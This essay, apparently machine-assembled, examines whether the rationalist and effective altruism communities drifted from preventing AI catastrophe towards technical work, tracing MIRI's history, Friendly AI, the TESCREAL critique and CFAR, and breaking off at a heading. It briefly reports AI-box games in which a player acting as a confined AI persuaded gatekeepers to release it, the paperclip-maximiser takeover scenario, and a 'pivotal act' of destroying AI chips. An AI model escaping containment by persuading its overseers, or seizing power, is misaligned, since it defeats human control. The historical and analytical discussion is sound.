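# Did the rationalist and effective altruism communities drift from saving the world to technical work for its own sake?

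## The two communities, and how a drift could be recognised

The rationalist community and effective altruism are two overlapping movements that grew up early this century, mostly online, around Oxford and in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many people in both came to believe that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, and from 2000 on they built institutes, funds and careers around preventing that. Much of the work is technical, at first in mathematics and later in machine learning, and some of it is done inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Critics, many of them members, say the work has become an end in itself, or has even brought the danger closer. Others answer that the aim stayed the same and people changed their minds about how to reach it.

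Rationalists gather around a group of blogs. Overcoming Bias opened in 2006, and in 2009 the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong, which became the centre of the community. Its members want to hold true beliefs (epistemic rationality) and to act in ways that achieve their goals (instrumental rationality). Their favourite tool is Bayesian reasoning, which means holding each belief with a degree of confidence and adjusting that confidence by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Plenty of rationalists have little to do with AI, but Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, before any of the blogs existed, and the fear of a machine far cleverer than people recurs throughout the community's founding texts.

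Effective altruism (EA), a name that dates from 2011, began with charity. Its adherents use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, giving equal weight to everyone's interests, and donate or choose jobs accordingly. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* traces the movement in part to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin a good suit to save a drowning child owes as much to a child dying of poverty far away. Some effective altruists extend this obligation to people not yet born. Because there could be a great many of them, preventing extinction can seem to be the way to do the most good, and it is a goal that effective altruists share with rationalists.

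Neither movement keeps a membership list. The EA Forum reports a large overlap between them and cites an estimate by the researcher David Moss that in 2019 effective altruism had 2,315 highly engaged members and between 4,700 and 10,000 in all. Some people describe themselves as "rationalist-adjacent" or "EA-adjacent", and some rationalists want nothing to do with effective altruism. This matters for a charge of drift because an engineer who reads LessWrong may never have held the aim he is accused of abandoning. It makes sense to count people who said they did the work because of the danger from AI, or who took money from donors who gave for that reason, whatever they call themselves.

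An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the motive. Because alignment research is defined by its purpose and capabilities research by its effect, one paper can be both, and much of the dispute is about such work. For example, an inventor may consider a method for getting a chatbot to follow instructions alignment research, and the method may also make the chatbot a better product.

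### When means become ends

Sociologists use the term goal displacement for an organisation's means becoming its ends. The German sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic account in *Political Parties* (1911). He had joined the Social Democratic Party as a student and held posts in it, and he wrote the book after becoming disappointed with it. In *Oligarchy*, a selection from that book, Michels argues that a party needs delegates because ten thousand people cannot deliberate in one hall. The delegates pick up skills that ordinary members lack, become hard to replace, and eventually become salaried professionals. A revolutionary party sends some of them to parliament, where they take up the work reluctantly and then carry on with "increasing satisfaction and increasing professional zeal".

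Michels also looked at who was rising within the party. The party had run a school for officials in Berlin since 1906. Of the 141 students in his count for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 found a post in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labour. He noted that those who went back tended to be discontented.

The displacement happened because the party now had a lot to lose. It had full treasuries, a national network of offices and thousands of leaders whose families lived on party wages, and one bold move against the state could have destroyed it all. So the leaders disowned the general strike and anti-militarist agitation, and protecting the organisation replaced the revolution its founders had built it for. The leaders kept the revolutionary vocabulary, though, so an unchanged mission statement is weak evidence that anyone is acting on it.

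The American sociologist Robert Merton described a displacement that requires no self-interest in his essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" (1940), which reappeared in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An effective bureaucracy needs its officials to behave reliably, so it trains them to be devoted to the rules. Over time they become devoted to the rules themselves and stop asking what the rules are for. In a phrase Merton quotes, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." When a case arises that the rule-makers did not foresee, the habits that usually make the office efficient cause it to fail.

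His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he meant to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau refused him his papers because he had left the country, although he had left as a valued member of an American expedition, on a ship under the American flag, for a base on land that Americans claimed. The residence rule presumably existed to show whether an applicant was committed to the United States, and by that measure Balchen was a very strong applicant.

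Merton thought vested interests were too easy an explanation for such behaviour. He argued that officials also take pride in their craft, as pickpockets do in pulling off a risky theft. He also borrowed the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of "trained incapacity", in which people respond wrongly because they rely on a skill that served them well in the past and haven't noticed that conditions have changed. Applied to AI, Michels's account would lead one to look at salaries and posts, and Merton's at the problems researchers are proud of being able to solve.

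Neither account describes a law of nature, although Michels spoke of one. *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, Tolbert and Hiatt's review of a century of research, describes the best-known exception, an American printers' union called the International Typographical Union. It kept two rival parties and a regular turnover of officers. Its officials earned little more than its members, the members could force a vote on any issue, and open opposition was respectable. Tolbert and Hiatt concede that no one can say which of these features kept the union from becoming an oligarchy. Still, the case suggests that wide gaps in pay and penalties for dissent are warning signs.

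Tolbert and Hiatt also retell the story of the March of Dimes, an American charity that raised money for polio research from the 1930s on. By the time the vaccine arrived in the 1950s, the charity had full-time staff, long contracts for its premises and great skill in managing volunteers, and it took up birth defects instead. Tolbert and Hiatt observe that studies of such cases tend to hint at the leaders' interest in survival without quite stating it. But the charity's decision also has an innocent reading, since an organisation that can raise money and organise volunteers is worth having, and birth defects are a real evil. The motive can therefore be unclear even when an organisation changes its goal publicly.

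### Three forms of the claim

People who say that the two communities drifted tend to run several complaints together, and it helps to prise them apart.

Drift by interest means that people chose problems because they found them absorbing, not because solving them would help. For example, a mathematician might spend ten unpaid years on a puzzle about ideal decision-making that will never apply to a real machine. He would gain no standing from it and would make the world no more dangerous.

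Drift by career means that people chose work for the prestige, the pay or the people they would work with. An engineer might find the puzzles of safety research dull but stay at a famous laboratory for the salary and the friends. Her work may still be useful, since how well a test detects dangerous behaviour doesn't depend on why she wrote it.

Reversal means that the work produced the opposite of its stated goal, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls "pessimization". It can happen even if nobody's motives change. A researcher who stays committed to the goal, takes a pay cut and dislikes the work may still publish a technique that lets companies sell stronger systems sooner. Commitment can even make reversal more likely. *Social Structure and Anomie*, an earlier essay by Merton, describes the opposite of goal displacement, in which groups are so fixed on a goal that they permit any method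 that promises to reach it. Someone who believes that dangerous AI is coming, and that only careful people should build it, has a motive to build it first.

Evidence for one of the three therefore does little to support the others. Sincere people at a laboratory could still have done harm. A community could also have failed its donors by spending twenty years on harmless puzzles, without hastening anything.

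### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative to drift is that the communities kept their aim but changed their beliefs about how to achieve it. Behaviour alone can't show which happened, because it depends on both what people value and what they think will work. Suppose three donors give to malaria charities. Each believes that alignment research has a 0.01 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 10 billion people, an expected value of a million lives, but that malaria nets are a better use of money. If all three then switch to AI, the switch alone doesn't show whether their values or their beliefs changed.

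The first donor has seen new results and now puts the chance of success at 10 per cent, which makes the expected value a billion lives. The second still puts it at 0.01 per cent, but has decided that future generations count and now values success at 10 trillion lives, which gives the same expected value. The third has made no estimate and gives because he likes the people at AI conferences. All three give the same amount, but only the third has drifted in the critics' sense. The first has responded to new evidence, and the second has changed his moral view, which some would call drift and others progress.

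Another possibility is that the membership changed while individual members kept the same priorities. Tolbert and Hiatt describe a tradition in organisation studies that treats an organisation as a set of competing factions, with its conduct at any moment reflecting the preferences of the winning coalition. To take invented figures, if 90 per cent of 2,000 early members put the mission first, and 3,000 people then join, of whom 40 per cent do, the overall share falls to 60 per cent though nobody has changed their mind. In movements of a few thousand people, this can happen quickly. In a selection model, a growing field also attracts people who want the status it has begun to offer.

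A community can also drift because some lines of work produce results that a funder or journal can check within a year, while others produce nothing visible for a decade. If money and students follow visible results, the checkable work will spread and the rest will shrink, even if everyone involved chose their first topic with the mission in mind. Whether that is a failing depends on what the results are about. A successful experiment is a good reason to do more experiments, provided that it bears on the danger and not merely on something related that is easier to measure.

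If changed beliefs explain the shift, neither the people nor the movement drifted from their purpose. Newcomers or survival could explain it without the veterans having changed, but the movement as a whole might still have moved away from its purpose, which is what a donor would care about.

### What would tell them apart

The mere fact that the communities turned to technical work is close to worthless as evidence, although critics often lead with it. People who sincerely think that the danger lies in machines pursuing unintended aims will want to learn how to give machines the intended ones, and that is a technical problem. EA Forum suggests that the deep technical expertise which much AI safety work needs is one reason why the movement went from asking members for donations to asking them for their careers. Bayesian reasoning makes the point exact. The odds of drift after seeing some evidence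 equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio:

P(evidence if they drifted) ÷ P(evidence if they did not)

Doing technical work is weak evidence that a community has drifted. Suppose a drifted community would do such work with a probability of 95 per cent, and one still trying to save the world would do it with a probability of 90 per cent. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance of drift should then raise that to only about 51 per cent. Enjoyment and good pay are weak evidence too, just as surgeons' enjoyment of their work and high pay are little reason to think they have stopped caring whether their patients live.

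Evidence is useful here if a community still faithful to its aim and one that had drifted would produce it at different rates. The best such evidence concerns what people gave up. If they dropped absorbing or prestigious work because it no longer served the aim, they acted against both pride in their craft and the wish to keep their jobs. Suppose 40 per cent of faithful groups would do this, and 10 per cent of drifted ones. If the chance of drift was 50 per cent beforehand, seeing a group do it lowers the chance to 20 per cent. Not seeing it raises the chance only to 60 per cent, because faithful people also cling to plans that do not work. Each case needs checking, because people give up little when they leave a project that has run out of money or move to something more prestigious.

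Reasons that people give in advance are worth far more than reasons they give afterwards, because people can justify almost any choice after making it. A researcher who writes down why a line of work should help, and what would show that it does not, makes a prediction about his own conduct that others can check. An organisation does the same when it names the conditions under which it would stop. People may honestly revise these conditions as they learn more, but we would then expect some of the revisions to be inconvenient for them, and some to come before the condition was about to be met.

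Data on money and people are the firmest evidence of a drift, and the hardest to interpret. According to EA Forum, 22 per cent of effective altruists in the 2019 survey said that since joining they had switched their first priority to the long-term future or existential risk, and 34.3 per cent of the movement's funding went to such causes in 2022. Figures like these show that priorities changed, but they fit all three donors equally well. They are more informative when they follow the same people over time, which separates veterans who changed their priorities from newcomers who arrived with different ones, and when they show which work lost its funding and on what grounds.

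Reversal needs a different kind of evidence because it depends on the work's effects, not on anyone's motives. The evidence has to bear on whether a technique, a company or a warning made powerful AI arrive sooner, or whether somebody else would have supplied the same thing a few months later. This can't be tested directly, so the evidence has to come from the timing of rival efforts, testimony from the people who made the decisions, and records of who used the work and for what.

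## 2000 to 2008: from hastening superintelligence to making it friendly

The first institute devoted to the danger from AI at first tried to bring about powerful AI sooner. In the 1990s many future rationalists met on email lists. The best known, Extropians, drew transhumanists, who want technology to free people from ageing, death and the limits of their brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote there as a teenager and later ran his own list, SL4. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person could discuss calmly.

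Much of the talk went back to an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in 1993 as the Singularity. Neither man thought it was clearly safe. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, notes that Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and that Vinge mentioned the physical extinction of the human race. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the worry to a wide audience with an article in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

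Three months later, on 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute stated its purpose on tax forms until 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" is a little misleading, because in 2000 Yudkowsky did not yet expect AI to be unfriendly. Wei Dai, an early designer of digital money who argued with him online for years, writes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) that Yudkowsky first planned to accelerate AI as fast as possible, assuming it would have good goals by default.

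### What Yudkowsky had assumed

The assumption rested on an argument that Yudkowsky later presented as a warning to others in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). He had reasoned that if some things really are right, a superintelligence is better placed than any human to find out which, and it will act accordingly. If nothing is right, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than the present one. In either case, building the machine loses nothing of value, so there is no reason to wait.

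He came to think that the first half of this was confused. As he recalls in *Could Anything Be Right?*, he had pictured a general-purpose superintelligence with nothing in particular built into it that was clever enough to reason its way to the truth about morality. But the machine has to start from some program. If its programmers don't know how to write a method for discovering what is right, they might hope the machine will find one itself, but somebody would still have to write the method it uses to find it. However many generations of AI follow the first program, the programmers have to put something into it that leads to morality and not somewhere else.

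He finally understood this through the idea of an optimization process, according to LessWrong's summary of a later essay in the series. An optimization process is anything that steers events towards a narrow range of outcomes. Natural selection is one, and it produced eyes and wings without intent or any understanding of what they were for. An optimizer's power doesn't determine its target, so a more powerful optimizer with the wrong target hits that target more reliably. In the best-known illustration, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2003, a superintelligence told to make paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. The machine may understand that people object, but its goal gives their objections no weight.

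Yudkowsky changed his mind slowly. LessWrong's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the change to roughly 2000–2003, with the final break in 2003. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he says that in 2001 he kept conceding that things might go wrong but never admitted that he had been mistaken. Whenever somebody challenged his strategy, he responded by "finding new justifications for just the same plan he pursued before."

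This sentence supports, more than any other in the series, the suspicion that the technical work was always the goal. Its author says he wanted to build the machine before he had some of his reasons for building it. He wrote the essays in hindsight to teach readers how to reason, so a story of error and awakening suited him. But people don't usually invent an admission that they clung to a plan after its rationale had gone. Burden also reports that he considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, including the texts that had made his name on the lists.

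On the other hand, his new belief was inconvenient for someone who wanted to build an AI quickly. It left him with an extra problem that he had earlier expected to solve itself, and it implied that succeeding at the original task might kill everyone. If he had only been protecting a favourite project, he could have chosen an easier justification.

### Designs for a benevolent machine

Yudkowsky published his first full attempt at the extra problem, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on 15 June 2001, in the middle of this retreat. In it, he set out the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought a benevolent AI would need, and warned against expecting it to have a human psychology. As Burden summarises the scheme, the AI's main goal is to become friendlier, and it starts with a provisional idea of friendliness that it revises by Bayesian methods as it gains experience.

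Yudkowsky also explained in the text why one project could matter so much. In his default scenario, an AI able to rewrite itself would improve so fast that it would have, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world. He thought nobody could prevent this. There would then be no second attempt and no rival to keep the first machine in check, so its goals had to be right from the start.

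Yudkowsky used a game to test whether people could keep a superintelligence locked up. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who could talk to the AI but was meant to keep it in. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists games in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005, and in all three the gatekeeper let the AI out. Three games between acquaintances are poor evidence about real machines, but they show that one person can talk another out of a firm resolution. That was enough for Yudkowsky's purposes, since a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than he was.

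That left the question of which goals to give it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, rather than follow a written list of human values. If someone who wants a drink reaches for a bottle he doesn't know is poisoned, a helpful machine would act on his wish for a drink, not his wish for that bottle. It would act only where these improved wishes agree across humanity. Burden points out that Yudkowsky offered this as a design philosophy, not a blueprint, and left open how much agreement is enough.

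The founder opens his 2004 proposal with jokes about how soon it will be out of date (he predicted a month, and it took two days), followed by a warning to beware of things that are fun to argue about. He already recognised what later critics would call drift by interest, and thought it dangerous enough to mention on the first page. It is unclear whether such a warning protects anyone, particularly when the proposal itself is about as enjoyable to argue about as anything in the field.

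### The plan to build it themselves

The institute's declared purpose was to create a superintelligence itself, though these texts can easily be read today as advice to whoever might one day build one. Wei Dai objected to this plan as early as 2004. He suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes to the Singularity, such as studying human cognition and preparing to amplify human intelligence.

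In 2025 Wei Dai argued that the plan had been a bad one even given what people knew at the time. A small team could never have been sure that it had found all the hidden safety problems. Switching the machine on would therefore have been reckless, and if the team sensibly declined to do so, its work would have been pointless. He compared the task with cryptography, where researchers publish proofs that a system is secure and the whole field has an incentive to find mistakes, yet some proofs turn out years later to rest on a false assumption. A group working fast and in secret would have had much less protection against error on a much harder problem.

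He also objects that Yudkowsky meant to rely on his own theory of what makes moral claims true, which most philosophers did not accept. He adds that success would have given a few people power over everyone else without their consent. One reader answered that a team can try to solve a problem without committing to use the solution, and that stopping is an acceptable outcome. This is a fair reply to the charge of recklessness, but it depends on whether people who have given years to a project are willing to conclude that they shouldn't finish it.

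Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the plan on different grounds in the same discussion. He understood its supporters to be saying that the plan was very bad but every alternative was worse. A large international project would also have to rely on some disputed moral theory, miss hidden problems and put somebody in a position to seize power. If a superintelligence is coming anyway, a plan's danger doesn't count for much until someone has compared the plan with the alternatives.

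It is hard to establish how long the institute kept to the plan, although the documents are clear for the early years. Burden finds that it later moved from trying to create advanced AI to addressing the safety of such systems, but cannot say exactly when. The institute, later renamed MIRI, changed its official mission in 2007. Yet Wei Dai quotes a statement from 2013 that Yudkowsky still usually spoke of MIRI, or at least "a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI.

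Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from October of that year, partly supports him. In it, Yudkowsky says that civilisation isn't dealing with the problem, "so our mission: just go do it." He adds that the work need not happen in MIRI's basement, but that it would have to be done by a project far more worried about safety than any then in existence. He sees little hope of handing MIRI's results to another group that is about to finish a dangerous machine. He thinks a team that starts with a friendly architecture can see which parts it is free to build as it likes, but that nobody can add such an architecture underneath an existing system.

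Two of the visitors doubted this. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, thought the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add safety. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked why a vision module built by ordinary statistical methods should make a whole AI dangerous. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to include one if all it did was learn about the world. He worried about the parts that chose actions, above all changes to the system's own code. The disagreement matters because if people can add safety later, a small team has much less reason to build the entire machine itself.

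Wei Dai originally described MIRI's plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but changed this to "world-altering" after objections from readers, including Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had spent hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. Habryka had understood the strategy to be making technical progress, building up a public research field and improving the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. After rereading the old threads, he was more willing to accept that there had been a real debate about going ahead and building a Friendly AI, but he noted that Yudkowsky had been fairly tentative and had thought it reasonable for others to try intelligence amplification.

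Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled a later, narrower version of the idea, in which an AI with a limited task would perform a "pivotal act". This meant a single intervention large enough to end the immediate danger, such as destroying the world's AI chips. Wei Dai objected that everybody would start making new chips the next day. Another participant tentatively dated the switch to this version to around 2016. Taylor thought it was unclear how far MIRI meant to carry out such an act itself and how far it was advising whoever could do so first.

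In 2026 Wei Dai said he thought MIRI still meant to build an AI in 2016 because it had planned to earlier, he could find no clear retraction, and he recalled Taylor telling him at some point after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards advanced AI. The intention is well documented from 2000 to 2006 and probable in some form in 2013, but it is uncertain after that because Dai's evidence is indirect.

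The plan may also have encouraged competitors. Wei Dai notes that Shane Legg first met the idea of human-level AI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky had introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes replies that talks and introductions are separate from MIRI's own plans to build AI, and that DeepMind took a quite different technical approach. The dates also complicate any charge of reversal, because Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence to come soon in 2000, and inspiring Legg served that goal. The introduction to Thiel is harder to excuse, because Yudkowsky had changed his mind by then.

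### The TESCREAL argument

In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former adherent turned critic, make the more sweeping claim that building a machine superintelligence was the project from the start. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now). They trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and hold that the same people, institutions and donors recur throughout it. In their view, the hope of a utopia in which enhanced or digital beings spread through space unites the bundle, with artificial general intelligence as the means of getting there.

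On this account, the people who want to hurry superintelligence and the people who warn of extinction disagree only about how to reach the same future, and safety research helps get superintelligence built. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the genealogy. Engineers test a product against a specification of its purpose, and a machine that is supposed to do everything has none. Gebru and Torres would rather people built systems with narrow, defined purposes.

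In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh likened an earlier version of the argument to a conspiracy theory and said that it left out transhumanism's left-wing and democratic strands. Ozy Brennan, in "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (2024), objected to treating groups with important disagreements as one. A movement's origins also don't establish what its current members want. Many effective altruists had never heard of the Extropians and joined out of concern about poverty.

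For the Singularity Institute itself, though, Gebru and Torres are largely right about the origins. It grew out of transhumanism, its founders wanted a superintelligence, and the hope of an enormously better future came before the fear of losing it. The early disputes fit their account less neatly. Wei Dai came from the same milieu and urged the institute not to make building an AI its priority. His preferred alternative, as he later spelled it out, was to produce more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection and try to delay AI until they grew up. That is awkward for anyone who denies the link with eugenics, but equally awkward for the claim that everyone in the bundle was working towards the machine. (Byrnes doubts that it would have helped, since more geniuses would speed up dangerous AI along with everything else.)

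In 2000 Yudkowsky thought that delaying superintelligence was the main thing to avoid, but by 2004 he thought that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe. This change matters more here than where the movement came from. In 2026 MIRI describes itself as having warned of extinction "for over two decades", which is accurate if the count starts around the time he changed his mind and excludes the founding years. The sensible baseline for judging drift is therefore 2003 or 2004, when the institute had both the aim of preventing disaster and a technical project meant to achieve it. It had no earlier period devoted only to preventing disaster. If anything, the technical work came first, so the question for the later years is whether people would give it up when they stopped believing that it would save anyone.

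## 2006 to 2017: rationality as a tool for the mission and as a pastime

By 2006 Yudkowsky had spent several years warning that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and few people agreed with him. He concluded that most of those who disagreed lacked the habits of thought needed to judge the argument. Someone who pictures a clever machine as a clever person, or who thinks a conclusion must be false because it sounds strange, will reject the argument however carefully Yudkowsky explains it.

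So Yudkowsky set out to teach people to reason. For about two years he published an essay almost every day on Overcoming Bias, on topics including probability, evolution and self-deception. The essays became known as the Sequences, and in 2009 he used them to start LessWrong. The journalist Tom Chivers, writing for UnHerd, calls the Sequences the founding text of the rationalist community.

In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), Yudkowsky explained that he had turned to creating rationalists after "years of bogging down" at his institute. He thought that many causes, from atheism to legalising marijuana, needed supporters who could face awkward facts, and that his own cause was only the extreme case of this need.

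Yudkowsky accepted that many of the people he taught would never work on AI. He asked the supporters of each cause to stop insisting that theirs was the best, because he thought such a claim needs much more proof and invites people to think of other good things they might support. An organisation he knew had failed to persuade people by telling them "This is the best thing you can do", while the X-Prize Foundation had done very well by offering rich people a cool thing to do. He wanted rationalists to confine arguments about the top priority to specialised forums. He also hoped that people whose causes left them isolated would find company, perhaps ten of them in any given city.

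He was therefore recruiting people who didn't share his aim, and asking those who shared it not to press it on the others. One commenter later doubted that people's reasoning had to be improved first. The commenter had persuaded a Christian friend of the danger from AI without changing how the friend reasoned about religion, much as environmentalists win people over without turning them into climate scientists.

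### Two warnings

Yudkowsky warned against losing sight of a goal before LessWrong existed. In *Lost Purposes* (2007), he uses an ordinary errand to show what keeping hold of a goal looks like. Someone wants chocolate, so he has to drive to the supermarket, and to drive he has to open the car door. In decision theory, opening the door has no value of its own here. Its value comes entirely from the chocolate:

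value of opening the door = P(getting chocolate if he opens it) × value of the chocolate

If the shop has sold out, the probability of getting what you went for falls to zero. Opening the car door then has no value, and nobody keeps doing it for its own sake.

Yudkowsky thought that people rarely lose track of plans they devised themselves, but that problems start when a plan passes through many people, because organisations can only reward what they can measure now. One Soviet shoe factory beat its quota by making many tiny shoes. Schools teach to the test because politicians want to look tough on education before the next election. Committees buy the textbooks, and the children who suffer from a bad one have no say in the choice.

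This is close to Merton's account of officials who become devoted to the rules. Yudkowsky adds that a swordsman can lose his purpose if someone else taught him to fight, because he may know how to parry without knowing why he should parry at that moment. People who learned to reason from the Sequences were in much the same position, because Yudkowsky taught his techniques for a purpose that many of them didn't share.

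Two months later Yudkowsky (2008), in *Something to Protect*, argued that people become good at reasoning only when they care about something more than about being rational. He asks readers to choose between saving 400 lives for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving 500, with a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. Some people choose certainty and think it the responsible choice. But suppose a man's daughter is one of the 500 and he doesn't know which one she is. She has an 80 per cent chance of surviving if he chooses certainty and a 90 per cent chance if he gambles, so he has a reason to do the sum. If he had believed that being rational means avoiding risk, he will drop that belief to save her. Someone whose pride depends on the belief may never find out it is wrong.

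Yudkowsky thought nobody could master the art of rationality without appreciating its beauty, so by his own standard a love of clear thinking isn't a sign of drift. But a reader named George Weinberg commented that people often take up an art for a purpose, come to practise it mainly for its own sake and eventually abandon the purpose.

The essay doesn't mention AI. When a reader asked what Yudkowsky himself had at stake, he replied that including it would have turned the piece into propaganda. He told another reader that he didn't expect to know for at least ten years whether he had succeeded. This weakens the argument when applied to his own cause, because a goal corrects bad methods only if people can see whether the methods are working. In 2021 somebody asked what the feedback had been, and another reader eventually answered, "Not good, I'm afraid."

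### Complaints from inside LessWrong

When LessWrong was only weeks old, Scott Alexander, who became the community's best-known essayist after Yudkowsky, argued in *Extreme Rationality* (2009) that its techniques did little for anyone's success. He asked what the blogs' training gained people in money, status, popularity or scientific discovery, beyond what they gained from the good sense of any intelligent, scientifically literate person. Another member had already invited readers to list such gains, and only a handful had replied. Alexander guessed that the correlation between the training and success was about 0.1, which would mean that differences in training accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in success (0.1² = 0.01).

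He thought that most people lack the willpower to carry out good decisions, so better decisions don't help them much. People also tend to reason well enough about practical matters, even when their political or religious beliefs are wild. A good pool player does something equivalent to solving differential equations, but studying calculus won't improve his game. And success depends on many other things, including height, social skills and luck.

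For a few days, Alexander recorded his conscious decisions, whether the special techniques had at least a one-in-three chance of changing each result, and whether he did what he had decided. The techniques rarely mattered, and he often ignored his conclusions. He admitted that the experiment was badly controlled. One reader replied that people still make large, avoidable mistakes, such as training for years for a well-paid job without checking their chances of getting it. But avoiding that mistake takes only the ordinary good sense that Alexander had excluded.

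Alexander wanted people to stop promising that LessWrong would make them successful, but he didn't want the site to become more practical. He defended coming for mental clarity alone, which he thought was why most readers had come. If he was right, rationality was a pastime there from the beginning, and the community didn't drift into treating it as one.

Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute wanted people to get better at pursuing their goals. In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), she discussed another community member's example of a would-be comedian who prepares for his career by watching old *Garfield* cartoons. She argued that wanting something doesn't show a person how to get it, just as an eight-year-old will fail a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones. She recommended choosing goals consciously, finding ways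 to measure progress, researching what works and experimenting. Her account explains a good deal of misdirected effort without any drift in goals, since the man watching cartoons still wants to be a comedian.

He may also be trying to convince himself that he is serious. *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, a LessWrong post from September 2010, describes people who go through the motions of studying and feel good about their diligence while giving little attention to the results.

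Patri Friedman, who had co-founded an institute to promote cities at sea, thought reading LessWrong was itself a distraction. In *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* (2010), he argued that the hard part of achieving a goal is directing attention to what matters, and that a blog full of entertaining ideas trains people to do the opposite. He also thought that readers were less likely to try anything harder because reading the blog felt like self-improvement. He didn't have this objection to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction about a scientifically minded wizard, because its readers knew they were reading for fun.

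Friedman pointed to research on expertise, which finds that useful practice takes effort, isn't enjoyable in itself and often needs a coach. He wanted local groups with paid teachers, and meetings that felt more like a gym than a bar. He had little evidence about LessWrong, mostly his own experience and that of friends he had asked, and he conceded that people who read it in their free time were doing themselves no harm. He judged the site by whether readers achieved their own goals, and he thought helping the world was usually a minor part of those goals, so his complaint had little to do with AI.

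Yudkowsky later agreed with much of this. In his preface to the 2015 book edition of the Sequences, he wrote that his largest mistake was not seeing that the hard part was practising the skills, not learning the theory. He also wrote that he had focused too much on belief and too little on action.

### The Center for Applied Rationality

Salamon and several colleagues founded the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012, after running trial camps at the Singularity Institute in 2011. Its workshops took about four days, and participants tried short techniques on problems from their own lives. A trigger-action plan ties an intention to a specific cue. For example, someone who wants more exercise might decide to take the stairs whenever they see the lift. In goal factoring, participants list everything they get from an activity and look for an easier way to get each thing. To test a plan, they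 imagine that it has failed, ask what probably went wrong, fix that and repeat the exercise.

None of this requires an interest in AI, and many participants had none. But in 2016 the Center announced that it would focus on AI safety and stop trying to be neutral between causes. Some supporters were dismayed. One donor said he had already limited his donations because he suspected the staff of favouring particular causes, and that he would now give nothing. He offered to give more than before to any neutral organisation that replaced the Center.

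The fullest objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the 2011 camps. He had expected rationalist tycoons, Olympians, professors and mayors, whose success would bring in more money for teaching people to think. Five years later he saw only a few fairly happy families of rationalists, an annual party and a couple of research institutes. He conceded that rationality had given awkward young engineers a social life and made them perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more productive, though he cited no measurements. The institutes bothered him because they worked on problems where no one could reliably tell whether they were succeeding until it was too late.

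One defender answered that the Center had helped people start companies and had brought others into effective altruism, where many gave to causes other than AI. He also credited it with part of the $10 million that Elon Musk pledged to AI safety after a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk. The institute's leaders had attended the Center's training, and its volunteers often came from the Center's circle. Another commenter thought the lawyer was treating existential risk as a luxury, and argued that if the danger is real and urgent, people have to work on it whether or not they can tell how well they are doing.

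The 2016 decision doesn't look like goal displacement. The Center had a staff, a curriculum and paying customers, so an organisation that cared mainly about its own survival would have been tempted to keep teaching everyone. The Center instead alienated some supporters to serve its original aim more directly. How much the staff gave up is less clear, because many of them wanted to work on AI anyway. According to the lawyer, he preferred a general approach and the mathematicians and engineers preferred a focus on AI mostly because of who they were.

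The Center had more trouble with its other aim, developing an art of rationality that worked. A former staff member suggested years later that the training might take ten years to show results, and that the Center's main contribution may have been finding able people rather than improving them. Salamon wrote in the same discussion that the Center's circumstances had gradually pulled its people towards activities less likely to produce such an art. One reason she gave was that it is hard to tell which techniques help.

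### Berkeley

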